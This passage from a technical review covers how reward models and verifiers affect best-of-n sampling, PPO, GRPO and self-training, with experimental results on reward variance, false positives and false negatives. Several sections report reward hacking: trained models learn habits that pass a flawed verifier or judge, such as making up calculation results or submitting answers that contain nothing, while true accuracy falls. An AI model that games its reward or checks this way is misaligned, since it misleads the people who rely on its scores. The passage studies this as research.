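| Built on Tulu, with training prompts like those used for PPO | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
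| The same, but deliberately spoiled with flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, with different training prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

Among the nine matched reward models, accuracy made almost no difference to the results of PPO. Training with the one that scored 49.8 on the benchmark produced a slightly better model than training with the one that scored 68.7. The three built on Llama Instruct scored highest both on the benchmark and in best-of-16 sampling, but PPO with them barely improved on the starting model. This happened even though Tulu and Llama Instruct share a pretrained model and differ only in their later training.

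The Llama-based reward models were the best of the 17 at choosing among Tulu's own answers, so they probably did not fail by misjudging what Tulu writes at the start of training. The problem seems to arise during training, either because the answers change or because the scores make a poor training signal. Malik and colleagues don't determine which, but they found that reward models slightly favor text from the model they were built on, and that a weaker KL penalty did not close the gap.

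In the published scores, the correlation also depends heavily on which reward models are included. Across all 17, benchmark score correlates with the PPO result at 0.72. Without the three spoiled reward models, that correlation is −0.72, and the correlation with the best-of-16 result drops from 0.92 to 0.66.

### Accuracy and regret

In an earlier study, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found a smaller difference between the procedures. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model served as the gold model with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured *regret*, the gold reward lost by optimising for the proxy instead of the gold model. If optimising for the gold model gains 2.0 points of gold reward and optimising for the proxy gains 1.5, the proxy achieves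 75% of the possible gain.

When measured on answers from a variety of models, the proxy's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the share of the gain kept under best-of-n sampling and 0.61 with the share kept under PPO. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to best-of-n sampling being more local and stable. But with test answers from the model they were optimising, the correlations were 0.64 and 0.65, so part of the apparent advantage of best-of-n sampling came from the test set.

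Wen and colleagues also found that the most informative test for best-of-n sampling compared middling answers with poor ones, while the most informative test for PPO compared very good answers with middling ones. This fits the mathematics of selection, in which stronger selection makes the result depend more on the top of the ranking. Accuracy on a single subject was also a weaker predictor under PPO. For mathematics prompts, accuracy had a correlation of 0.61 with the best-of-n result but only 0.15 with the PPO result. They suggest that different kinds of prompt influence each other during PPO, much as errors can spread between prompts in self-training.

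Later studies mostly find that best-of-n results are a poor guide to PPO results, but not all of them find PPO results harder to predict. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three kinds of reward model did about equally well in best-of-n sampling, but two of them quickly led to reward hacking in PPO. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of individual users' preferences, the benchmark's ranking of reward models predicted PPO results better than best-of-n results, though both rank correlations were weak (0.37 for PPO and 0.26 for best-of-n).

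### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* why accuracy can matter so differently. They prove that a reward model that ranks every output correctly is always optimal for best-of-n sampling, because it picks the truly best of whatever n samples the language model draws, regardless of the sizes of the scores.

They matter for *policy-gradient* methods, the family that includes PPO. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the language model tends to write, no score is far from the average, so training pushes every output up or down only slightly. Razin and colleagues measure this by the *reward variance* for a prompt $x$:

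$$\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)] = E\left[(r(x,y)-\bar r(x))^2\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model, $y$ is one of its outputs, and $\bar r(x)$ is the average score of its outputs for the prompt $x$. The variance equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two random outputs. It depends on both the reward model and the language model, so the same reward model can give clearly different scores to one language model's outputs and nearly identical scores to another's.

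They prove that policy-gradient training needs time at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3 to raise the average proxy or true reward by a given amount. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer.

For example, reward model P might rank all five egg answers correctly but shrink every gap between their scores to a hundredth of its true size. Reward model Q might score the best answer far above the rest but rank the other four in reverse order.

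| Answer | True reward | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| B. Six to seven minutes, with a note on egg size | 2.0 | 0.020 | 2.0 |
| A. "Six minutes, then cold water." | 1.0 | 0.010 | 0.0 |
| D. "It depends on the egg." | 0.0 | 0.000 | 0.1 |
| C. The confident guide that gives twelve minutes | −0.5 | −0.005 | 0.2 |
| E. "Twelve minutes." | −1.0 | −0.010 | 0.3 |

As before, the base model gives each answer a fifth of the time, so its average true reward is 0.30. In the policy gradient calculation, training can adjust each answer's probability separately.

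| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Reward variance | 0.0001 | 0.56 |
| True reward, best of 2 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| Initial speed at which policy gradient raises true reward | 1 | 49 |
| True reward, one round of exponential weights with β = 1 | 0.31 | 1.15 |

P is much better for best-of-n sampling, and Q is much faster for policy gradient. Q's advantage is only speed, since P would also lead to answer B with enough training.

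Razin and colleagues tested this with a gold reward model and a 2.8-billion-parameter language model. They trained five proxy reward models, varying how many of the training comparisons used the language model's own outputs. They made a sixth reward model by shrinking the gold scores 1,000-fold on half of the prompts, which leaves every ranking correct. Its reward variance was 0.11, against 0.31 to 0.63 for the five trained proxies. Although the proxies were only 59% to 66% accurate on the language model's own outputs, training on the sixth model raised gold reward significantly more slowly than training on the proxies. In the first couple of epochs, training on one proxy even worked better than training on the gold reward itself.

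After one epoch, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own outputs. Its correlation with the average of variance and accuracy was highest, at 0.94. These correlations were calculated across only six reward models, one of which the researchers built to illustrate their argument. In three other experiments with a smaller language model, the correlation with variance alone was between 0.26 and 0.41. The correlation with the average was 0.89 and 0.73 in two of them but only 0.29 in the third, where the reward models trained on comparisons had similar variances.

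High variance also speeds up the exploitation of errors. In a test of four published reward models, one had the highest variance for every language model. Training on it raised proxy reward the most, but it was inaccurate, and gold reward did not rise accordingly. Razin and colleagues also found that long training on a proxy can make gold reward level off early or fall. Training on more accurate reward models typically reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence.

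### Implications for self-training

None of these comparisons includes self-training, and Razin and colleagues leave open which properties of a reward model matter for it. The rest of this subsection is therefore inference. Which properties matter probably depends on whether the selection rule uses samples' ranks or the sizes of their scores.

Training on the best k answers to each prompt uses only how the reward model ranks the answers. Since exact training on best-of-n winners is equivalent to best-of-n sampling, a reward model that ranks answers perfectly should again be optimal, however small the differences between its scores. Fine-tuning also gives a winner the same weight whether it won by 0.01 or by 3 points, so low reward variance should not slow training.

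Exponential weights depend on the sizes of the scores, so variance should matter for them much as it does for policy gradient. When β is large compared with the differences in score, one round raises the average proxy reward by about the variance divided by β. Consistent with this, *Learning from Failures* (2026) found in simulations that the advantage of reward-weighted over plain fine-tuning tracked the same kind of ratio. If scores are too close together on every prompt, a developer can compensate by lowering β. With β = 0.01, reward model P in the example would give a true reward of 1.39. But no single β would suit the perfect ranker that Razin and colleagues built, because its scores are 1,000 times closer together on half of the prompts.

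Ignoring the size of score differences is harmful when the ranking is wrong by a small margin. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three explanations of Schrödinger's cat. A reward model scored the correct one 4.48, a version with one wrong word 4.47, and a longer version with the same mistake 4.66. Training on the single best answer would use only the long wrong one. Exponential weights with β = 1 would give it 38% of the weight and the correct one 31%. Rank-based training thus avoids the slow learning that low variance causes, but a small systematic error in the scores can give a wrong answer all the weight.

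The mismatch between Tulu and the Llama-based reward models may not hurt a single round of training on best-of-16 winners, because the same selections scored well in the best-of-16 test. In later rounds, as in PPO, the reward model would score outputs from a model that training has already changed, so the mismatch could start to matter.

### What the correlations leave out

A correlation across reward models shows whether better-scoring ones tend to give better results. It doesn't reveal what any one of them gets wrong or which errors they all share. If every reward model overrated long answers, and this lowered each resulting language model's score by two points, the correlation would be the same.

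Shared errors of this kind are common. RM-Bench varies the style of right and wrong answers separately. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model with the highest average accuracy at the time, was right on 70.1% of all comparisons. It was right on only 46.6% of those where the wrong answer was longer or more heavily formatted, and on only 28.4% of such comparisons in mathematics. Thirteen of the 20 best reward models did worse than chance when the wrong answer had the longer or more heavily formatted style.

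Two reward models with similar accuracy can also fail differently under stronger selection. Wen and colleagues found that gold reward fell for nearly every proxy when they used one gold model but hardly fell when they used another, although some of the proxy-gold pairs had similar accuracy. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters in the same reinforcement-learning recipe. Training with the smallest tended to raise the reward by making answers longer, while training with the largest kept lengths much more stable. Reward models that scored higher on the original RewardBench did not always produce better trained models, and susceptibility to reward hacking mattered more.

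Better measures may narrow the gap. In *R-Align* (2026), which studied reward models that write out their reasons, accuracy on one benchmark correlated at only 0.37 with the results of reinforcement learning, while a score that also included the quality of the reasons correlated at 0.95. However, the accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, and a range that narrow makes a weak correlation likely. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared 13 reward models and found that accuracy measures that account for how harmful each error is predicted results better than ordinary accuracy, but it still describes robust evaluation as an open problem.

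The test conditions also matter. Malik and colleagues used n = 16, and for PPO they reported the best checkpoint from each reward model's runs, so a later decline would not appear in their scores. The reward model described earlier, which is perfect except for one string of odd tokens, would score very well in such a study because its flaw does serious damage only at much larger n.

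## Experiments on tasks with checkable answers

Comparing reward models can't reveal an error that all of them share, and a gold reward model may have the same flaws as its proxies. Researchers can largely avoid both problems with code and mathematics, where they can check each output against a large set of tests or an answer key. They can then measure how often an ordinary verifier is wrong, or add known kinds of errors to an accurate one.

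*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors in reinforcement learning, reports that different verifiers tend to err in different directions. Programs that compare a final answer with a key err mostly by rejecting right answers written in an unexpected form. Unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and check the results, err mostly by accepting wrong programs. Language models acting as judges also tend to accept wrong answers too often. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model verifier rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

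For code, even the stricter check can be wrong. MBPP is a set of short Python exercises with a few tests each. Its original tests accept 15.3% of the base-model programs that an extended set of tests rejects, but the survey reports that only about half of those accepted programs were wrong on inspection. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), two people each reviewed 15 programs that language models had labelled as false positives, and one agreed that 10 were wrong and the other that 12 were. Published false-positive rates for code may therefore be somewhat too high.

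### Resampling programs until one passes

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used the original tests of MBPP and HumanEval, a similar benchmark, as the verifier and the extended tests as the ground truth. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval exercise and 50 per MBPP exercise.

The success formula given earlier implies that the precision of an accept/reject verifier limits the accuracy resampling can reach. Stroebl and colleagues found that this limit was lower for weaker models, because a larger share of their programs that passed the original tests failed the extended ones. For several models, the limit was below GPT-4o's accuracy with a single program, so they couldn't have matched GPT-4o however many programs they wrote. One program that was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list also turned decimals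 into integers, but it passed because the original tests contained only integers.

That analysis treats a wrong program as no worse than no program, so Stroebl and colleagues also scored the models with a penalty. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong program that passed the tests lost c points, and finding no passing program scored 0. With c = 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models tested, even with no penalty for computation. When c was high enough, the best number of attempts was zero.

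A passing program is worth returning only if its chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c), which is 80% for c = 4. On easy exercises, a passing program appears within a few attempts, so the exercises that remain are mostly hard ones, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong. Once fewer than 80% of the newly passing programs are right, further attempts lower the average score.

This decline has a different cause from overoptimisation of a scored reward model. Drawing more samples produces answers to exercises for which the system would otherwise have returned nothing, but it doesn't make the accepted program for a given exercise worse on average. The decline was steep for Llama-3.1-70B and gradual for the Code Llama models, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

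Iyengar reanalysed the same programs and found what looks like the opposite. The share of *wrong* programs that passed rose with a model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The two findings can both hold if the stronger model writes far fewer wrong programs. Suppose that a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%, and that the tests accept every right program. With those two false-positive rates, 88% of the weak model's passing programs are right, compared with 97% of the strong model's.

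A false-positive rate measured on one model therefore may not apply to another. This matters for self-training because each round changes the model whose outputs the verifier checks.

For reward models with a pass mark, part of the effect comes from a general shift in scores. Iyengar compared wrong MATH-500 answers from the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more wrong answers from the larger version. After an adjustment that let 90% of each version's right answers pass, only 9 did. Such a shift would affect self-training with a fixed pass mark but not best-of-n sampling, which compares scores only within one set of samples.

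### Majority votes and panels of judges

A simple way to choose among sampled solutions to a math problem without a verifier is majority voting, which returns the most common final answer. On 128 problems from the MATH benchmark, Llama-3-8B-Instruct eventually produced a right answer to 98% of them, but Iyengar found that the accuracy of majority voting stayed near 43%. Voting succeeds only when the right answer is the model's most common one. Drawing more samples identifies the most common answer more reliably, which doesn't help when that answer is wrong.

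Language-model judges don't depend on the popularity of an answer, but they make some of the same mistakes. Iyengar analyzed published verdicts from eight judges on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Of 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems, a third were accepted by at least six judges. The next table compares a single call with a majority vote of nine calls, each to a randomly chosen judge. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

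| Effect of nine calls instead of one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | 5% higher | 25% lower |
| Acceptance of right answers | 3% higher | 7% higher |
| Average precision ceiling | about 72% in both cases | from 56.9% to 63.8% |
| Right answers returned | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 points with 4 samples, +4.8 with 64 |

The judges' errors on GPQA were apparently random enough for voting to cancel many of them. On MATH-500, the errors were mostly systematic, and voting slightly reinforced them.

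Taking the highest-scoring answer instead of a random accepted one also helped on MATH-500 but not on GPQA. Iyengar tested the scores of Weaver, a system that combines many weak verifiers. On MATH-500, the top-scoring answer was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% with judges. On GPQA, it was right about 43% of the time, less often than an answer chosen with a single judge call.

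False negatives do the most damage when there are few samples. In one test, an AI agent fixed 32.5% of real software issues with one attempt at each. When the system submitted only fixes that a language-model checker rated 0.5 or higher, the figure fell to 25.1%, because the checker rejected some good fixes and there was no second attempt to replace them.

### Self-training behind a strict check

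Stroebl and colleagues warned that developers who collect training data by resampling would pass the verifier's mistakes on to the next model, but they did not test this. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested it in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*. Their first task was to write a complete computer game from a one-paragraph brief, using the game engine Godot. The benchmark includes a model that judges how the games look, but cosmetic changes raised its art score to 1.8 times the original with the game's code unchanged. Zhou and colleagues therefore chose a pass-or-fail check, which requires the game to start without any error in reading its code or loading its files.

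They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-14B, on 111 reference games and then repeated four steps:

1. Have the current model write eight games for each training brief.
2. Keep at most two per brief that pass the check and are not duplicates.
3. Add these to the reference games.
4. Fine-tune the original Qwen model again on the enlarged set.

The evaluation used 25 briefs for four kinds of game absent from training. The share of games that started cleanly rose from 8.8% to 13.6%, then 30.9%, then 42.2% over three rounds. Repeating the whole procedure with three other random seeds gave averages of 13.3%, 26.4% and 43.7%.

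This steady climb is compatible with the mathematics. A fixed pass mark has no further effect after one exact round, but real training is far from exact. The first round added only 67 games, and the model still failed most of the time afterwards, so the check had many failures left to remove. Later rounds also supplied better samples. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the first round with the same number of games from a later model, clean starts reached 22.4% instead of 13.6%.

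To isolate the effect of the check, the researchers reran the first round with a lenient check that only opened and closed the project. This check accepted 887 of the starting model's 888 games, although only 73 passed the strict check. They again trained on 67 games, but 54 of these were broken. The new model had 8.6% clean starts, no better than the starting model. Copying 67 of the reference games instead gave 5.6%, so extra training data alone did not produce the gain.

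A weakness of this experiment is that the same strict check selected the training data and measured the result, so the result could not reveal the check's mistakes. The check can pass a game that starts cleanly but has nothing to do with the brief, which is not what a player wants. Zhou and colleagues had a separate model judge whether each game followed its brief, and never used those verdicts in training. The last column below is the second column divided by the first.

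| Round | Starts cleanly | Starts cleanly and follows the brief | Share of clean starts that follow the brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 8.8% | 5.0% | 57% |
| 1 | 13.6% | 7.4% | 54% |
| 2 | 30.9% | 12.4% | 40% |
| 3 | 42.2% | 14.4% | 34% |

The model became almost three times as likely to write a working game that followed its brief. But clean starts rose almost fivefold, so the true reward improved less than the proxy. One reason may be that training favored games that start over games that fit the brief. Another is that the later models got games to start for harder briefs, which are also harder to follow. The judge is also imperfect, since it approved only 19 of the 25 reference games.

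### What wrong training samples cost

To study precision more closely, Zhou and colleagues used APPS, a set of programming problems with hidden tests. They fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on 300 reference solutions, and it then solved 20.4% of 470 new problems on the first attempt. Next, they built training sets that each contained 1,300 programs written by the model. The sets covered the same problems and differed only in how many of the programs were correct.

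| Right programs in the training set | Gain in accuracy (points) | Gain if proportional to precision |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.39 | 7.4 |
| 87.5% | 6.32 | 6.5 |
| 75% | 5.37 | 5.5 |
| 50% | 3.59 | 3.7 |
| 25% | 1.89 | 1.8 |

The gains, averaged over 23 training runs, fell almost exactly in proportion to precision, so a set with half its samples correct produced about half the gain of a fully correct set of the same size. False positives reduced the gains but caused no net harm, even when they made up three quarters of the samples.

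Part of this loss must come from the incorrect programs themselves, not just from the lack of correct ones. In another test, Zhou and colleagues cut a training set from 944 correct programs to 708. Accuracy fell by 0.9 points, which chance could explain. Adding 236 incorrect programs to the same 708 lowered accuracy by a further 1.3 points.

Still, the damage was much smaller than exact training would cause, since a model that perfectly imitated a set of wrong programs would never be right. Training on 1,300 wrong programs that were only valid Python syntax left first-attempt accuracy unchanged, although the chance of solving a problem within eight attempts fell by 3.2 points. Training on programs that passed at least half of the tests but not all of them raised accuracy by 2.1 points, compared with 5.2 for fully correct programs. The reference solutions remained in the training data throughout,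 which probably helped. Wrong programs for different problems may also have little in common that a model could learn, while a program that nearly works contains much that is useful to learn.

Wrongly rejecting correct programs had no detectable effect on accuracy. In further experiments, Zhou and colleagues always trained on 944 programs and changed only which ones the verifier accepted. When a quarter of those programs were wrong, accuracy fell by 1.58 points. When the verifier instead rejected three quarters of the correct programs for every problem, accuracy changed by −0.03 points, with a 95% interval from −0.74 to 0.63. In filtered self-training, another correct program can take the place of one that was wrongly rejected.

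This result depends on drawing enough samples. The researchers sampled 48 programs per problem, so enough right ones survived to fill each problem's quota. A verifier that rejected every right answer to some problems would remove those problems from training, and the experiment does not measure the effect of that. A strict verifier also requires more samples to get the same number of accepted ones. In the game experiment, it accepted about one in 12.

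### More sampling helps only with a precise check

Drawing more samples did not compensate for a poor verifier in an experiment by Zhou and colleagues on APPS. They drew either 8 or 32 programs per problem, then trained on 900 accepted ones. With a strict check, drawing 32 programs instead of 8 raised accuracy by 1.62 points. With a partial check, which accepted programs that passed at least half of the tests but not all, the gain was 0.31 points, indistinguishable from zero. The strict check with 8 samples beat the partial check with 32 by 1.78 points.

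The comparison puts partial credit at a disadvantage because this version of the check excluded all fully correct programs. Zhou and colleagues also tested a more realistic version that also accepted those programs, and it scored within about one point of the strict check at a fixed amount of sampling.

Extra samples help training mainly by producing right answers to problems the model rarely solves, but a verifier's precision is lowest on those problems, as in the earlier example of lucky guesses. Suppose a very accurate verifier accepts every right answer and only 1% of wrong ones. If it accepts one in four answers to a problem, 3% of the accepted answers are wrong. That share rises to 15% if it accepts one in 16, and to 64% if it accepts one in 64. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a study of repeated training on best-of-n samples in mathematics, had human experts recheck accepted answers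 and found the same trend.

Stroebl and colleagues observed this pattern in resampling, and here it appears in a training set. A false positive on a hard problem gives a user one bad answer, but when a developer keeps the same number of samples from every problem, the hard problems supply many of the wrong samples that the next model learns from.

### Why rejected right answers matter more under GRPO

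Most experiments on verifier errors use reinforcement learning and not filtered self-training. The usual algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a relative of PPO that uses other samples for the same prompt as the baseline. It draws a group of outputs, and if output i has reward $r_i$, training pushes its probability up or down in proportion to its *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

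Suppose a model gives eight right answers to a problem. With a perfect verifier, all eight get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model doesn't change. If the verifier wrongly rejects two of them, the six accepted answers each have an advantage of 0.58 and the two rejected answers each have an advantage of −1.73, so training makes two right answers less likely. Filtered self-training would train only on the six accepted answers.

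This group contains no wrong answers, so false positives can't affect it. False negatives can therefore do more harm than false positives under GRPO when the model is usually right.

Zhou and colleagues tested this with the same 4-billion-parameter model on 50 problems that it initially solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. They made the verifier reject 25% of correct programs or accept 25% of incorrect ones.

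| | Accurate verifier | 25% of wrong programs accepted | 25% of right programs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with no training signal | 48.8% | 36.7% | 14.1% |
| Programs that were truly right during training | 69.6% | 62.9% | 60.8% |

The false negatives gave the model more to learn from, but much of it was wrong. Accuracy on new problems was 1.9 points lower with false negatives than with false positives, but this effect is less certain, with a 95% interval from 5.1 points lower to 1.0 point higher.

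Gupta and Joshi, however, report an experiment by Rad and colleagues in which false positives did more harm. Reinforcement learning ended at 14.6% accuracy with mostly false positives and 16.0% with mostly false negatives, against 20.8% with an accurate verifier. A likely reason for the disagreement is that the models differed in how often they were right. If a model is right 70% of the time, rejecting 25% of right answers corrupts 17.5% of all rewards, while accepting 25% of wrong answers corrupts 7.5%. If it is right 20% of the time, the same error rates corrupt 5% and 20% of rewards, respectively. If this explanation is correct, false negatives matter more under GRPO as the model improves.

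### Random and learnable errors in reinforcement learning

Models trained by reinforcement learning can tolerate many random verifier errors. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed GRPO mathematically and found that whether the model improves or gets worse depends only on whether the verifier accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. If it does, random errors mainly slow learning down. If it accepts wrong answers more often, wrong answers come to dominate the model's output. The same condition applies to filtered self-training.

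Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested random errors by training Qwen3 8B on MBPP exercises. With some probability, they reversed every test result for a group of eight programs. The average score late in training was within 1 point of the score without errors at every rate they tried up to 20%, and about 2 points lower at 30%. The intervals are wide, and the one at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

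Reversing a whole group is an unusually mild error because it negates every advantage. If it happens to 20% of groups, the average push is still in the right direction, at 60% of its original size. Errors on individual programs did more damage. At a rate of 10%, the best score was about 0.86, compared with 0.90 without errors and 0.89 with whole-group reversals, though Plesner and colleagues ran the individual-error experiments only twice.

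They also drew new errors each time a prompt came up, so nothing about a program made an error more likely. When language-model judges replaced the tests, the errors were no longer random. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the model's score reached 0.70, then fell to 0.65 while the judge's scores kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.87. Each result comes from one run. Even with the weaker judge, the model ended well above its starting score of 0.49, so the decline was overoptimisation but not net harm.

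Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error directly. They trained models by GRPO on sums of long decimal numbers, for which they could compute every true answer. With an accurate verifier, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. They then added different errors:

- Moderate random errors, and rejection of right answers in a common format, slowed learning but left final performance about the same.
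- Accepting answers that were close to the right one stopped progress early. Within about 50 steps nearly every wrong answer was close enough to pass, so the model had no reason to become exact.
- Accepting any answer that contained a particular word either stopped progress early or destroyed the model's ability, depending on the word.

The words affected accuracy differently because of what else the model did when it used them. One word usually appeared with ordinary step-by-step arithmetic, and final accuracy was 64.3%, according to the survey by Gupta and Joshi. Another appeared with a habit of writing out a calculation as code and making up the result, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. With an accurate verifier, accuracy was 85.6%.

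Egashira and colleagues explain the results by how often the base model produces the feature and by the average *true* advantage of outputs that have it. A common feature leads to collapse if those outputs are worse than average and to a plateau if they are better. A rare feature of poor outputs usually does no harm, because training removes it before it can spread.

A verifier with a lower overall error rate can still lead to worse results. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the verifier accepted, so that it accepted them on only one side of the true value. The verifier made fewer errors at the start of training, but the results were worse, apparently because the model learned to miss consistently on that side.

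Training against a real verifier amplifies its errors in some experiments but not in others. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained small models by reinforcement learning against the original MBPP tests. False positives did not become more common during training, and there was little effect on new exercises. The tests for a given exercise always accept the same wrong programs, but the gaps differ from exercise to exercise, so a model can't learn one trick that works on all of them. Models can sometimes learn such a trick when a judge grades their outputs. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment on mathematics in which 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly because the models learned to submit outputs with no answer in them.

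The survey concludes from such cases that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. But 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. This is a concern because an experiment on a Qwen model could make a bad verifier look adequate. Random rewards raised one Qwen model's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, while models from other families gained little or got worse.

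### Learnable errors in filtered self-training

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiments of Egashira and colleagues with filtered self-training. A calculation can show that the effect should be similar if a bad habit is easier to learn than the task.

Suppose that 2% of a model's outputs follow a habit that never gives a right answer but that the verifier always accepts. The other outputs are right 20% of the time, and the verifier judges them perfectly. Each round trains the model on the accepted outputs. After a round, the habit is exactly as common in the model's outputs as it was among the accepted ones, but the accuracy of the other outputs rises by only five percentage points, about as much as one strict round achieved on APPS.

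| Round | Outputs that follow the habit | Outputs the verifier accepts | Right outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 22% | 19.6% |
| 1 | 9% | 32% | 22.7% |
| 2 | 29% | 50% | 21.3% |
| 3 | 58% | 72% | 14.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 88% | 8.2% |

The verifier's score rises steadily, while the true reward peaks after one round and then falls far below the base model's. Outputs that exploit the verifier become more common because they always pass, whereas real attempts at the task usually fail.

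If all questions were equally hard, best-of-16 sampling from the base model, with the same verifier and a random choice among accepted answers, would return a right answer 89% of the time. Exact self-training would reach 91% after one round and stay there, because it would learn to reproduce right answers as easily as it learned the habit. The collapse happens only if the error is learnable and the model learns the real skill slowly.

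Zhou and colleagues' results don't contradict this. The false positives they added were ordinary wrong programs, which probably had no simple feature in common, and they varied the precision within a single round. Their game experiment ran for three rounds, but its check was exact for the outcome it measured.

### A loop that keeps the errors its verifier misses

Some self-improving systems train on corrections to the answers that a verifier rejects. In a cascade, a cheap language model (the student) answers each question, a stronger model (the verifier) checks the answer, and an expensive model replaces it if the check fails. The replacements can serve as training data for the student. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) points out that this loop corrects only the errors that the verifier detects. A wrong answer that the verifier accepts goes to the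 user and is never corrected.

Verifiers can accept a large share of wrong answers. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a student with half a billion parameters and 55% of those from one with 14 billion. This matches the pattern Iyengar found for unit tests. On harder problems, a stronger verifier reduced the share from 42% to about 5%, but it also rejected many right answers. It sent 46% of questions to the expensive model, although only 39% of the student's answers were wrong.

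Rajput and colleagues then ran the loop with a 7-billion-parameter student. Between 14% and 32% of the answers that users received were wrong, but the verifier's estimate was about 3% and barely changed from round to round. The loop had made the student worse, while the error rate of an untrained copy stayed near 13%. Training on corrected answers to its hardest questions seems to have disrupted the student, and eventually damaged even the format of its answers. The errors the verifier missed don't explain this decline, but they would have hidden it from anyone watching the verifier's figures. The result comes from one training run.

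The real student never improved, so Rajput and colleagues simulated a working loop in which a simple classifier learned to sort inputs into ten classes and the verifier accepted everything in one region. They compared training only on corrections with a version that also trained on accepted outputs, as self-training does.

| Simulated loop | Wrong answers that reach users |
|---|---|
| No training | 33% |
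| Corrections and accepted outputs | 30% |
| Corrections only | 25% |
| Perfect verifier | 0% |

Training on accepted outputs lost more than half of the improvement because it taught the student to repeat mistakes the verifier had missed. It still did better than no training, since what the student learned elsewhere carried over to the region the verifier could not check. The error rate measured by the verifier was about 5% in both trained versions.

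## Systems judged by people

There is no answer key for whether an explanation is helpful or a translation reads well. Several teams have used a learned reward model to select such outputs or to train the model that produces them, then asked people to rate the results. Most of the systems below date from 2021 to 2024 and are far less capable than current models, but the ratings show how human approval changed as proxy reward rose.

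### Best-of-64 against PPO

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) used a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 to answer questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The model searched the web, collected quotations and wrote an answer that cited them. The team trained a reward model on about 16,000 human comparisons of answers, then used it for best-of-n sampling, with n up to 64, and for PPO with a KL penalty. The base model for comparing the two methods had learned by imitating human demonstrations.

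People preferred the best-of-64 answers to the base model's answers 68% of the time, and they preferred the PPO model's answers to the base model's 58% of the time. Those rates correspond to gaps of 0.75 and 0.32 on the reward model's scale. Best-of-n sampling from the PPO model was hardly better than best-of-n sampling from the base model.

Nakano and colleagues suggest four reasons for the difference, only one of which concerns errors in the reward model. The reward model was trained mainly on comparisons of imitation and best-of-n answers, so it may have been harder for best-of-n sampling to exploit than for PPO. The other three reasons are that 64 attempts use more computation, that they let the system visit many more websites and evaluate the findings afterwards, and that PPO needs careful tuning. They also point out that when the two methods are combined, both exploit the same reward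 model, and PPO makes the model's answers less varied, so best-of-n sampling has less to choose from.

The result doesn't generalise to every setting. In the AlpacaFarm experiments, people preferred PPO to best-of-1,024 sampling, though 1,024 was well above the best n. Baselines also matter, since tuning the imitation model more carefully closed much of the gap that Nakano and colleagues had first seen between it and PPO.

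They also trained a second reward model on separate comparisons and found that it predicted human preferences for best-of-n answers well. However, they endorse it only where no reinforcement learning was involved. This supports using a gold reward model to study best-of-n sampling at moderate n, but gives less support to gold-model results for PPO.

### Mistakes that raters share with the reward model

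A reward model trained on people's judgements can learn their mistakes, and people with the same blind spots won't notice when a procedure exploits those mistakes. Nakano and colleagues found that their raters had trouble spotting subtle hallucinations, false statements that look plausible at a glance, so they did not directly test whether their system hallucinated less than GPT-3.

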